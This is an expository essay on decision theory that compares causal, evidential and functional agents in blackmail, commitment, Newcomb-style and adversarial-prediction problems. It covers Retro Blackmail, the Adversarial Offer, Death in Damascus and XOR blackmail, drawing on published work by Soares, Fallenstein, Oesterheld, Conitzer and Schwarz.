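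If only one side can bind itself, that side has the advantage even if the other speaks first. Suppose that the seller in Schelling's imaginary culture speaks first, but only the buyer believes in the oath. The seller can still come down from $19,000, but the buyer's offer of $16,000 is final.

The Baron needs commitment to turn his bluff into a real threat. Schelling compares this to leaving the other party with the "last clear chance" to avoid an accident, as when a driver speeds up until he can't stop and the other driver has to yield. But a binding rule needs a clear trigger. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* describe "salami tactics", in which an opponent takes steps too small to set off the threatened response. If the Countess sent 9 units instead of 10, the Baron would presumably not want his device to publish the letters over one missing unit.

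### Would a functional agent carry out a failed threat?

Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that functional agents don't need binding precommitments because they can adopt the best predisposition "on the fly". If so, a functional Baron might not need a commitment device. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes such an agent paying Parfit's driver even after reaching safety, because it reasons that it would otherwise have died in the desert.

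Suppose the Countess can read the functional Baron's decision procedure and has just refused to pay. The Baron compares the outputs his procedure could give in response to a refusal. If it returns "reveal", she foresees this and pays, and he gets 10. If it returns "keep silent", she foresees that and refuses, and he gets 0. He therefore reveals the affair and loses 100. He justifies this by imagining a world in which she paid, just as a functional target justifies refusing by imagining a world in which no letter arrived.

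If the Countess never misread the Baron, she would never refuse him when he was going to reveal, so a policy of revealing hurts him only when she makes a mistake. Let *a* be the probability that she correctly forecasts how he would respond to a refusal, and suppose she pays whenever she expects him to reveal. A Baron who would reveal gets 10*a* − 100(1 − *a*) on average. A Baron who would back down gets 10(1 − *a*), because she pays him only by mistake. Revealing is the better policy only if *a* is above 11/12, or about 92%. Against a less perceptive Countess, a functional Baron should make the threat but not carry it out.

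The functional Baron's threat therefore relies more on the target's model of him than on his model of the target. If the Countess knows nothing about his procedure, or would refuse any blackmailer, her decision doesn't depend on what he would do. Revealing the affair would cost him 100 and gain him nothing, so he keeps silent, as a causal Baron would. He has to judge whether her choice depends on his procedure, and FDT has no general method for that.

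He may also have a reason not to make threats. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an agent might believe that if it decides to extort others, agents that reason similarly are more likely to extort it. An updateless agent might therefore choose its policy as if it were equally likely to be the threatener or the target. In the Baron's game, the payment moves 10 units from the target to the threatener, so the average payoff across the two roles is zero if every threat succeeds and negative if any fails. This is a good argument against blackmail for an agent that expects to face many others like itself. It is weak for an agent confident that it will only ever be the threatener, unless that agent is updateless and its choices are strongly correlated with those of other agents.

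### A causal blackmailer with a commitment device

A causal Baron can get the same 10 units with a device that will publish the letters if the Countess refuses. Turning it on before he makes his demand causes her to pay, so he gains 10 units instead of 0. He can therefore justify turning it on by ordinary causal reasoning, and he should be willing to spend up to 10 units on the device. The table shows how the different Barons do against a causal Countess.

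| Baron | What the Countess expects after a refusal | Baron's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, no device | He will keep silent | 0 |
| Causal, with a device | The device will publish the letters | 10 |
| Functional, no device, and she can read his procedure | He will reveal the affair | 10 |
| Functional, no device, and she assumes he is bluffing | He will keep silent | 0 |

A functional Baron has the advantage if no reliable device is available and the Countess can examine how he decides. Two programs can easily arrange this by exchanging source code, but it is much harder for two people. A causal Baron has the advantage if the Countess can inspect a device but can't examine how he decides.

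The Countess's policy can matter more than either Baron's theory. If she followed FDT, she would refuse both Barons as long as they wrongly threatened fewer than 10% of the people who would refuse. A Baron who recognized this would leave her alone, whether or not he had a device.

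## Can a causal agent protect itself in advance?

A causal agent that expects blackmail can protect itself by visibly committing to refuse before the blackmailer makes her forecast. The commitment would cause her to expect a refusal and leave the agent alone, so CDT recommends making it. Once she has made her forecast, the commitment can no longer change it and would only stop the agent from paying, so CDT recommends against it.

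A causal agent values a commitment to taking one box very differently before and after the prediction. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an agent that commits before the prediction averages $990,000, while a causal agent that makes no commitment averages $11,000, so the day before the prediction the commitment is worth up to $979,000. The day after, it would only make the agent leave $1,000 behind, and the agent would pay up to $1,000 to avoid it.

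In blackmail, the value of committing to refuse also depends on how often the blackmailer wrongly threatens people who would refuse. If she threatens 10% of them in Counterfactual Blackmail, a committed agent loses $15 million on average instead of $100 million, so the commitment is worth $85 million. In Mechanical Blackmail, it is worth at most $1,000. A functional agent makes this comparison after the letter arrives, but a causal agent has to make it and act on it before the forecast.

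Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem into two stages. The first ends once the predictor has gathered the information he will use, possibly long before he makes his prediction. Burgess thinks you should commit yourself to taking one box during the first stage, when you can still influence whether the million goes into the box, but that the rational choice in the second stage is to take both.

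To protect itself in advance, a causal agent has to do more than make up its mind. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes having an extra option that settles a later act, such as rewriting one's own program, from having the willpower to carry out any plan. Only the extra option helps a causal agent, because an agent that kept to a plan by willpower when another act had better effects would no longer be following CDT. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, compares binding to turning one's future self into an automaton. On his view, a rational agent can take one box because it bound itself earlier, but it can't rationally decide to take one box when the time comes.

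### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent that cannot bind itself also loses good deals. Parfit (1984) made this point in *Reasons and Persons* with the original version of the desert story. A motorist breaks down in the desert at midnight and stops the only other driver, a stranger. The motorist has no money on them but promises a great reward for a ride home. However, the motorist never does anything they believe will be worse for them, and they can't lie convincingly. Once home, they would gain nothing by paying. Both of them know this, so the stranger leaves the motorist in the desert for the night.

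Parfit argues that the motorist cannot decide to keep the promise, even though deciding would get them home, because you cannot decide to do what you know you will not do. To sincerely decide to pay, the motorist would have to believe that they sometimes act against their own interests, and they know that they don't.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver is 99% accurate and being left behind costs the equivalent of $1,000,000. A passenger who would pay the $1,000 fare has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. One who would not pay has an expected loss of $990,000. A binding promise made in the desert is therefore worth up to $979,010 to a causal agent. The same is true for an evidential agent, which would also keep its money once it was safe. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that the problem would still be important if the driver were only fairly good at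 reading faces.

With the driver, as with the blackmailer, a commitment would help a causal agent by making a different forecast true.

### Is it rational to change with time?

Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess and, in conversation, Joyce accept that a rational agent may commit to one act and later prefer another. The obvious defense of such an agent is that its situation has changed. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) rejects CDT for other reasons but finds this defense easy to make. It adds that evidential decision theorists cannot fairly object, because when both boxes are transparent, an evidential agent would pay to commit to one box before looking but would take both after looking.

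*Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess, 2012) compares Newcomb's problem to the toxin puzzle, in which someone offers you a fortune if, at midnight, you intend to drink a mildly poisonous liquid the next day. You will either have the money or not before it is time to drink, so you have a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it.

Schwarz goes further in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, arguing that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future acts like those of another person. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Similarly, an agent's earlier and later choices may add up to a bad plan even though each was the best available at the time.

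Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. Under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT for future problems at the first opportunity, which they take as a sign that the theory is flawed by its own standards. They also argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should be rational to behave predictably as though one had. An agent that does this doesn't need to make commitments, which take foresight and can use significant resources.

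Parfit describes a case in which any plausible theory of rationality implies that a man should make himself act irrationally. A robber threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. Refusing is dangerous, but so is giving in, because the robber may then kill the witnesses. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and he begs the robber to go on hurting him. The robber can no longer get anything by threats, so he has every reason to flee. Taking the drug was rational, even though the man's acts under its influence are irrational. A theory can therefore imply, without contradicting itself, that people should make themselves violate it.

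That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't make CDT's need for commitments harmless. Meacham gives an example of a harmless failure to endorse oneself. An agent knows that a coin landed heads and expects to forget it, so it wants its later self to bet on heads whatever that self believes. That later self is missing information, whereas a causal agent facing Newcomb's problem wants to restrict a later self that has the same goals and has forgotten nothing, which is harder to excuse.

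Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne suggested in 2004 that a theory is not to blame when it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham rejects this principle and observes that it would not fully protect CDT anyway, because no commitment an agent makes can affect a forecast the predictor made before the agent was born.

### The agent that CDT would build

A causal agent that could rewrite its own program would not need to make commitments one at a time. According to Soares and Fallenstein, it would rewrite itself so that all its later acts are the ones with the best effects as judged from the moment of rewriting. The new agent takes one box if the predictor relies on information gathered after the rewrite, because the rewrite can then influence the forecast. If the information is older, the new agent takes both boxes, as the old one would have. A comment on *Can you control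 the past* uses the nickname "Son-of-CDT" for this agent and notes that it still neglects correlations that existed before the rewrite.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an agent that is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, it makes itself cooperate, since the copy will inherit the change. If its first chance comes after the copying, it doesn't rewrite itself, because the change would not affect the copy. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both cooperated. The agent's preferences are the same in both cases, which differ only in when it can first rewrite itself.

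Preparing for problems that an agent has no particular reason to expect is more of a gamble. Schwarz imagines Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, but people who had committed to one-boxing in the original get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000. This problem is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, but an agent choosing a commitment cares only about how likely it is to face each problem. A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. This seems right about promises but is less clear for blackmail, because some blackmailers threaten everyone, and a commitment to refuse would then leave the agent worse off.

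### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein designed Retro Blackmail to exploit the limits of such a rewrite. The stakes are those of Counterfactual Blackmail, but the researcher now holds the AI system's original source code. Events happen in this order:

1. The researcher obtains the original code.
2. The system, which knows the whole situation, gets a chance to install a patch that would make it refuse to pay.
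3. The researcher uses the original code to predict what the system will do, including whether it will install the patch. She releases the virus only if she is confident that it will pay.
4. If she has released the virus, the system either pays $100 million or loses $150 million.

Installing the patch looks like the obvious choice. If the system would install it, the researcher will see this in the original code and leave the system alone.

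A causal system disagrees. The researcher's forecast depends on what an instance of the original program would do, and the system's choice has no causal influence on that instance. Let *p* be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. The system holds *p* fixed and compares:

- Install the patch: lose 150*p* million dollars on average
- Decline it: lose 100*p* million dollars on average

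Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* sets out this comparison. The patch looks worse whenever *p* is above zero, because it seems to have no benefit and would stop the system from paying if the virus came.

The system would even pay to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein note that it could, without inconsistency, be certain that the simulated instance will decline the patch. It would then expect the virus whatever it did, so the patch would appear to cost it $50 million. It would therefore pay $49 million to keep the patch out and then $100 million to the researcher, whereas a system that accepted the patch for free would have lost nothing.

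This mistake, if it is one, comes from the way a causal agent imagines its own choice. Suppose an engineer installed the patch without consulting the system. The researcher, looking only at the original code, would not know about the patch. She would release the virus, and the patch really would cost the system $50 million. A causal agent evaluates its own decision to install the patch as though it were the engineer's interference. A functional agent instead supposes that the original program returns "install" wherever it runs, including in the researcher's forecast.

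Soares and Fallenstein argue that the system would decline the patch even if it were offered before the researcher obtained the code, because the original code has been fixed since the system began to run. The agent that a CDT agent would build has the same weakness.

### Do people have original source code?

The result depends on a strong assumption about the researcher's information. She learns from the original code how the system would answer a threat and whether it would protect itself in the meantime, and she never checks what it actually did. If she could inspect the patched program before releasing the virus, the patch would cause her not to release it, so a causal system would install the patch.

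Nobody can obtain a person's source code, and a human blackmailer can usually take another look at the target. Barnett quotes a version of Newcomb's problem that comes closer to the assumption, in which a psychologist makes his forecast from facts such as a person's genes, childhood or responses to inkblots. It is hard to believe that such evidence could show whether a particular adult would later sign a particular contract. But the forecast need not be very accurate. A risk-neutral blackmailer who would gain $100 million if the target paid and lose $150 million if the target refused would find the threat worth making if she were more than 60% sure of payment. The nearest human equivalent may be an old reputation for giving in. If a blackmailer relies on it and never learns that the target has changed, binding oneself to refuse doesn't prevent the threat and leaves one worse off.

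The assumption is more natural for software. A program's developers, and anyone who copied its original code, can run that code to see what it does.

### Following the plan one would have made

A causal agent that can't bind itself could perhaps act as though it had. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modified theory, policy-CDT, that tells an agent to follow the plan CDT would have committed to earlier. They raise it as a possible reply to a game in which a causal agent pays to avoid its own later choice. A policy-CDT agent would also refuse an ordinary blackmailer, without a device or contract to bind it, as long as it follows the plan CDT would have committed to before the blackmailer made her forecast.

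It is hard to decide how far back the agent should go. Oesterheld and Conitzer test the suggestion that it should follow the plan it would have committed to just before its first decision in the problem. In their example, an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Just before the peppermint decision, a CDT agent would have committed to taking one box, so on Saturday it takes one. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision comes on Saturday, after the scan, and it takes both. Whether the agent first faces a trivial decision about a peppermint therefore makes a difference of nearly a million dollars. By the same rule, a target of blackmail might refuse or pay depending on whether it had decided anything before the blackmailer studied it.

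The objection is damaging because policy-CDT was supposed to remove an arbitrary dependence on timing. Oesterheld and Conitzer give another example, in which a husband and wife share a bank account, have the same beliefs and follow the same decision theory. She makes the first choice in a sequence and he makes the second. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unclear how policy-CDT should treat the couple, although for practical purposes the two could be one agent.

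A fixed starting date would solve the peppermint problem. Barnett proposes that an agent's policy is located in the earliest physical system that faithfully implements its decision procedure. For an AI system, this is the original source code, which causes both the researcher's forecast and the system's later behavior. Barnett's agent evaluates policies from that starting point, so it installs the patch in Retro Blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein had claimed that a version of CDT that chooses policies would still pay. Barnett attributes the disagreement to the different times at which each side locates the policy.

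Barnett has to limit how far back to trace the agent's policy, because in a deterministic universe one could trace it to the beginning of time. The proposed stopping point is sensible, and trivial actions like eating a peppermint don't change it. But the agent must now reason as though it could choose code that someone wrote years ago. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes because they think an agent shouldn't reason this way about the past. Policy-CDT can therefore protect an agent from old forecasts only by giving up much of what attracts them to CDT.

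### Ordinary protections

People who cannot rewrite themselves have other ways to ensure that refusing is better than paying when a threat arrives. These methods suit a causal agent well because they change the consequences of paying.

A reputation for refusing to pay deters later blackmailers only if they know about it. A blackmailer who gets her money usually has no reason to announce it, so a target may be able to pay in secret and still seem unyielding. Parfit similarly argues that a purely self-interested person does best to appear trustworthy and break promises when nobody will notice, which works only for people who can hide their intentions.

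An agent can remove the temptation to give in to a threat by delegating the decision. For example, a wealthy target could place its money with a trustee who has instructions never to pay blackmail. This fails if the target can take back control in an emergency, or if the blackmailer doesn't know about the trustee.

An agent can sign a contract that penalizes it for paying a blackmailer. In Mechanical Blackmail, the penalty would have to exceed $999,000 to make refusing cheaper than paying. Like the house buyer's bet that Schelling described, such a contract fails if the contract's other party will cancel it for a fee.

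A legislature is harder to negotiate with. A law against paying covers everyone, so a blackmailer knows that it applies without studying each target. Italy, for example, passed a law in 1991 to freeze the assets of kidnap victims' families. The weakness is again secrecy, since both the blackmailer and the target want to hide a payment. If the fine for paying were $2,000,000, the target in Mechanical Blackmail would still pay unless it thought the chance of being caught was at least 49.95%.

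The economist Robert Frank argued in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* that emotions can serve the same purpose as contracts. In one of his examples, a thief covets a man's $200 briefcase. Prosecuting the thief would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings, so a purely self-interested owner would not prosecute, and a thief who knows this will steal the briefcase. A thief would leave it alone if he knew that the owner would be angry enough to prosecute anyway. Anger can protect a target of blackmail in the same way, if it is strong enough and the blackmailer can predict it.

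A hitchhiker who is prone to guilt could get the ride. If breaking the promise would hurt more than losing $1,000, a causal passenger will pay on reaching the city, and a driver who can read faces will believe the promise because the passenger shows no sign of lying, such as a blush. But nobody can acquire a conscience or a temper on the spot because it would be useful, and a person whose anger deters most blackmailers may still be too angry to pay one who threatens them anyway.

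## Can money be taken from an agent without threatening it?

A causal agent that never gives in to threats can still lose money to someone who predicts its choices and offers it a deal. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, a causal buyer pays more for a box than it is worth on average, although he could have kept his money. An evidential buyer declines the box but will pay the sender of a carefully worded letter that makes no threat.

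### The Adversarial Offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller has two closed boxes priced at $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer cares only about his average winnings, and he cannot make a random choice that she is unable to predict.

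| Seller's prediction | Box 1 holds | Box 2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

The box he buys is empty if she predicted his choice correctly and contains $3 otherwise. He therefore pays $1 and gets back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, a loss of $0.25. An evidential buyer expects this loss if he buys either box, so he buys neither.

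A causal buyer holds the contents of the boxes fixed, because his choice cannot affect yesterday's prediction. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the probabilities he assigns, before choosing, to her having predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. They add up to 1. In his view:

- Box 1 is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂.
- Box 2 is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁.

These two probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. The buyer values buying that box at ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, which is better than the $0 he gets by walking away. This holds whatever he believes about the prediction, so he always buys a box.

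Once he has paid, his purchase is part of his evidence, so he agrees with the seller that the box is 75% likely to be empty. He could have foreseen that he would regret the choice.

A buyer who follows functional decision theory declines if the seller's prediction depends on his decision procedure, because he reasons that whichever box he bought would probably be empty. If she instead based her prediction on a gene that makes people prefer one side to the other, he would apparently treat the boxes' contents as fixed and buy one, as a buyer who follows causal decision theory does. If her predictions were still 75% accurate, he would also lose money on average.

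### Why this is harder on CDT than Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent gains $1,000 and can say it took all the money available. Because it expects the opaque box to be empty, it would never pay more than $1,000 to play, so nobody can profit by inviting it. In the Adversarial Offer, by contrast, a causal agent that buys ends up poorer on average than if it had declined.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that no theory can win the most money in every problem, since a predictor could always reward people for following some other theory. But rewarding other people doesn't make an agent hand over money it could have kept. Someone might also stick with CDT because nobody is likely to offer them Newcomb's boxes, whereas a seller who can predict agents who follow it has a reason to seek them out.

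A causal decision theorist could reply that the evidential buyer is offered better boxes. If the seller correctly predicts that he will decline, both boxes are full, and he passes up a profit of $2. That is true, and it resembles the causal explanation of why one-boxers are rich. But it does not explain why the causal buyer should pay $1 for a box when he knows that he will value it at $0.75 once he has bought it.

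### Paying to avoid one's own choice

The causal buyer might still find $3. Oesterheld and Conitzer make his loss certain by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She does not predict whether he will accept, and he cannot bind himself on Monday to decline the boxes on Tuesday.

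On Monday, a causal buyer expects to buy a box the next day and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays $0.20 to avoid being offered the box. The two offers form a Dutch book, a set of offers that are each acceptable when made but together guarantee a loss. He would have kept all his money by refusing both.

The seller does not need to predict perfectly for this to work. She could also let a third party make the prediction and fill the boxes, which answers the objection that a Dutch book is unfair if the bookmaker knows more than the customer. A simpler scheme, in which she sells him a box and then charges a small fee to take it back, might not work, because a buyer who expected to return the box might not buy it.

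The buyer disagrees with himself because CDT treats present and future choices differently. On Monday, he treats Tuesday's purchase as evidence about what is in the boxes, but on Tuesday, when the purchase is his present choice, he ignores that evidence. The problem is Tuesday's choice, since an evidential agent who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the $0.20.

The seller made her prediction before either choice, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The agent therefore can't justify changing its mind with the usual defense in Newcomb's problem, that it has since lost its influence over the box. Policy-CDT would refuse to pay on Monday but would still buy a box in the original offer, where there is no earlier choice.

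Some philosophers doubt that Dutch books reveal irrationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that Dutch books are among the most influential arguments for maximizing expected utility, which CDT also requires. They find it odd to accept Dutch books for that purpose but not as an objection to CDT. In any case, the argument from the single offer does not depend on how we judge sequences of choices.

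### Can the buyer be unpredictable?

If the buyer could choose between the boxes by flipping a fair coin that the seller couldn't predict, his box would be full at least half the time, and he would gain at least $0.50 on average. A causal decision theorist might therefore say that nobody could exploit a sufficiently unpredictable agent.

To avoid losing money, the buyer would have to be completely unpredictable, because the seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in each box she expects him to leave. A causal buyer still expects to gain at least $0.05 by buying one of the boxes, but he loses 5.5 cents on average. People are rarely completely unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and whose wins reportedly outnumbered its losses by 61% after some 2.2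 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly. Denying that a predictable agent really follows CDT would imply that no such program could follow it.

Even a buyer who has a coin may not use it. By causal reasoning, tossing the coin is worth the average of the two boxes, which is never more than the better box is worth. So he has no reason to toss it unless he values the boxes equally, and even then he could just as well pick the box that comes first alphabetically. The seller can also break the tie by adding a cent to one box.

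The seller can also punish randomizing by watching the buyer and removing the money from the boxes if he takes out a coin. Randomizing would then cause the boxes to be empty, so a causal buyer leaves the coin in his pocket and chooses a box as before. Leaving both boxes empty in advance whenever she predicts a coin toss may not work, because a buyer who suspected this might think both were empty and keep his money.

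### Choices that undermine themselves

Philosophers call a choice unstable if leaning toward it makes another option look better. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted his choice and will be waiting in that city.

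*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) gives a version in which the man values his life at $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. Suppose he is 90% confident that he will stay, and so 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. By causal reasoning, staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. He therefore leans toward fleeing, but this is evidence that Death will be in Aleppo, which makes staying look better again.

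James Joyce, following a model of deliberation by Brian Skyrms, suggests that the man should keep revising his beliefs until staying and fleeing look equally good. This happens when he is 50.05% confident that he will stay. If he then chooses at random with those probabilities, nearly half the time he pays a dollar to flee to Aleppo and dies there. Evidential and functional agents expect to meet Death in whichever city they choose, so they stay and save the dollar.

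In a variant by Yudkowsky and Soares, the man values his life at $1,000,000 and can pay $1 for a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. He believes he will certainly die without the coin and has a 50% chance of surviving with it. Yet a causal agent refuses to buy it, because when it evaluates going to either city, it already assumes about a 50% chance of survival.

*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) defends indifference to such a coin. Death has already chosen a city, so the coin might cut the man's risk of dying from 100% to 50%, but it might equally raise it from zero to 50%. However, the man is sure that Death will be in whichever city he chooses, so he should expect the coin to help. The argument would be more convincing if he thought Death could be wrong. The case also shows that a causal agent might not pay even a trivial sum for the unpredictability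 that the buyer of the boxes needs.

### Would ratification help?

An option is ratifiable if it still looks best by causal reasoning once the agent knows that it will choose it. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable option. Some causal decision theorists want to restrict agents to ratifiable options, but if the buyer in the Adversarial Offer has to choose predictably, he has none. If he knows that he will buy box 1, he thinks box 2 is at least 75% likely to be full and would rather buy that. If he knows that he will buy neither, he thinks each box is at least 75% likely to be full, so he would expect an average profit of at least $1.25 from buying either one.

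If the buyer has a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict, buying each box half the time is ratifiable and makes money. But if the seller fills neither box when she predicts that he will toss the coin, this option isn't ratifiable either, because a buyer who knew that he would toss it would expect both boxes to be empty and would prefer to buy nothing.

In *More troublesome sequential choices* (2021), Schwarz replied that Oesterheld and Conitzer had criticized the wrong kind of CDT. They assume that the buyer evaluates his options using the beliefs he had before deliberating. Schwarz thinks an option must be best by the beliefs the buyer has when he chooses it. On that version, CDT recommends neither buying a box nor declining, and the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer profits on average, does better than an evidential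 buyer and has no reason to pay the $0.20.

If she can foresee it, there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining is still better than buying, though he could understand someone who said that rationality doesn't settle the question. An agent that expected to buy a box might then reasonably pay the $0.20, but CDT would not have recommended buying one.

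This reply clears CDT of the charge of recommending a losing purchase, but it leaves the theory without advice when the buyer faces a good predictor, which is when the buyer most needs it. It is also hard to explain why declining is better without mentioning that people who buy a box usually find it empty, a fact the buyer can't use in causal reasoning.

Schwarz is more troubled by a case from Dmitri Gallow. An agent must take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor has forecast which box the agent will end up with, and has put nothing in that box, $100 in the one after it and a $100 debt in the one before it.

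Suppose the agent has taken box A. If it is going to swap, the predictor has probably foreseen that it will end up with B, so A contains the $100 debt and B is empty. Swapping then costs $60, while keeping A would cost $100. If the agent is going to keep A, the predictor has probably left A empty and put $100 in B, so swapping would gain a net $40. Swapping looks $40 better in both cases, so a causal agent swaps. If the predictor is infallible, the causal agent always loses $60, while an evidential agent keeps its box and loses nothing.

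Remaining undecided does not help, because swapping looks better whichever way the agent is inclined. Schwarz compares the case to Newcomb's problem, arguing that the predictor in effect puts a debt in causal agents' first box and leaves evidential agents' first box empty. Causal agents therefore do worse because of the situation they face. He accepts that this favoritism is subtler than in Newcomb's problem, since the causal agent's options are no worse when it first chooses a box.

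### Cautious versions of CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a causal buyer might avoid the loss by not using a single set of probabilities. He could consider several sets, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and another in which box 2 is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. If each box had a 25% chance of being full in its worst case, buying it would have an expected value of −$0.25, so he would buy neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better there whatever the probabilities.

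This also works against a more accurate seller, as long as the buyer considers, for each box, the probabilities he would have after buying it. The drawback is that he turns down both boxes even though he knows at least one is full. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept one of the two bets in such a case. But following that principle is what exposes the ordinary causal buyer to losing money, so it is not a decisive objection here.

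Solomon proposes risk aversion instead. He discusses the Frustrater, a similar problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A predictor puts $100 in B if she expects the agent to take A, $100 in A if she expects it to take B, and $50 in each if she expects it to take the envelope. The two boxes always average $50, so an ordinary causal agent never takes the envelope. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and her errors are evenly divided, the agent wins an average of $7.50.

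Lara Buchak's theory lets an agent give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. In Solomon's example, the agent squares that chance. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected it to take the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. Either box then has a 75% chance of holding at least $50 and a 25% chance of holding $100. The agent values each box at 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25, so it prefers the $40.

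Solomon acknowledges that this depends on the agent's beliefs and on how much it dislikes risk. An agent that was sure the predictor expected it to take the envelope would take a box, since both boxes would then hold $50. He leaves open whether it is rational to be averse to risks in utility itself. If that aversion is irrational, he thinks causal decision theorists can dismiss the appeal of the envelope as a common mistake about risk.

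Solomon does not discuss the Adversarial Offer, but his formula gives limited protection against it. A buyer who thinks a box has a 50% chance of being full values it at −$1 + 0.5² × $3 = −$0.25, so he declines. But a more accurate seller can offer more. If she is right 90% of the time and puts $5 in each box she expects him to leave, at least one box is worth −$1 + 0.5² × $5 = $0.25 or more to him. He buys one and loses $0.50 on average.

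### A letter that changes nothing

Someone with inside information can take money from an evidential agent by asking for it in a letter. Soares and Fallenstein devised the scheme, and Yudkowsky and Soares give a household version called XOR Blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is greedy but famously honest finds out whether the rumor is true. She also predicts whether the owner would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter that explains the scheme and asks for the money. Then she decides whether to send it:

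| | Owner would pay | Owner would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter | Letter |
| No termites | Letter | No letter |

If the predictor is never wrong, an owner who follows evidential decision theory and receives the letter reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. So she pays. But the house either had termites or didn't before the predictor wrote the letter, and paying doesn't change that.

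In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name because people don't normally use "blackmail" this way. The predictor didn't bring the termites and will do no harm if the owner refuses to pay. So an owner who follows causal decision theory refuses here, though they would pay in Mechanical Blackmail to stop the program. Paying here would cost $1,000 without changing the chance of termites.

A functional owner also refuses to pay, but the two owners disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose both have received the letter and do have termites. The causal owner thinks that if she had paid, she would still have had the letter and the termites, but $1,000 less, which means that an infallible predictor would have been wrong. The functional owner thinks that the letter would never have come, though she would still have had termites.

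### What the letter costs

In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, Evidential Blackmail, an AI system that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal and asks for $100 million on the same terms. The system's average loss depends on how it would respond:

| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Average loss |
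|---|---|---|---|
| System would pay | No letter; loses $150 million | Letter; pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
| System would refuse | Letter; loses $150 million | No letter; loses nothing | $0.6 million |

Both systems lose $0.6 million on average to scandals. The one that would pay loses another $99.6 million on average to the researcher. She could demand anything below $150 million, however unlikely the scandal was. She would collect more often if scandals were rarer, because she gets her money only when there isn't one.

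She would have to be right about 99.8% of the time to get $100 million. If she were right 99% of the time about both payers and refusers, most of the refusers who received a letter would get it by mistake, and refusing would imply only a 28% chance of a scandal. An evidential system would pay up to about $43 million to avoid that news.

If the researcher is never wrong, a system that would refuse to pay receives a letter only when there really is a scandal, so the letter is a free warning. Yudkowsky notes that the researcher has little reason to write to such systems, except perhaps to convince agents that use evidential decision theory that she is honest.

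### Why self-knowledge does not rescue EDT

The tickle defense is the usual answer to the charge that EDT makes agents pay for good news. It lets an evidential agent smoke in the smoking lesion problem. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) sets out Ellery Eells's general argument for it. Eells argued that a hidden cause can influence an act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the cause by acting.

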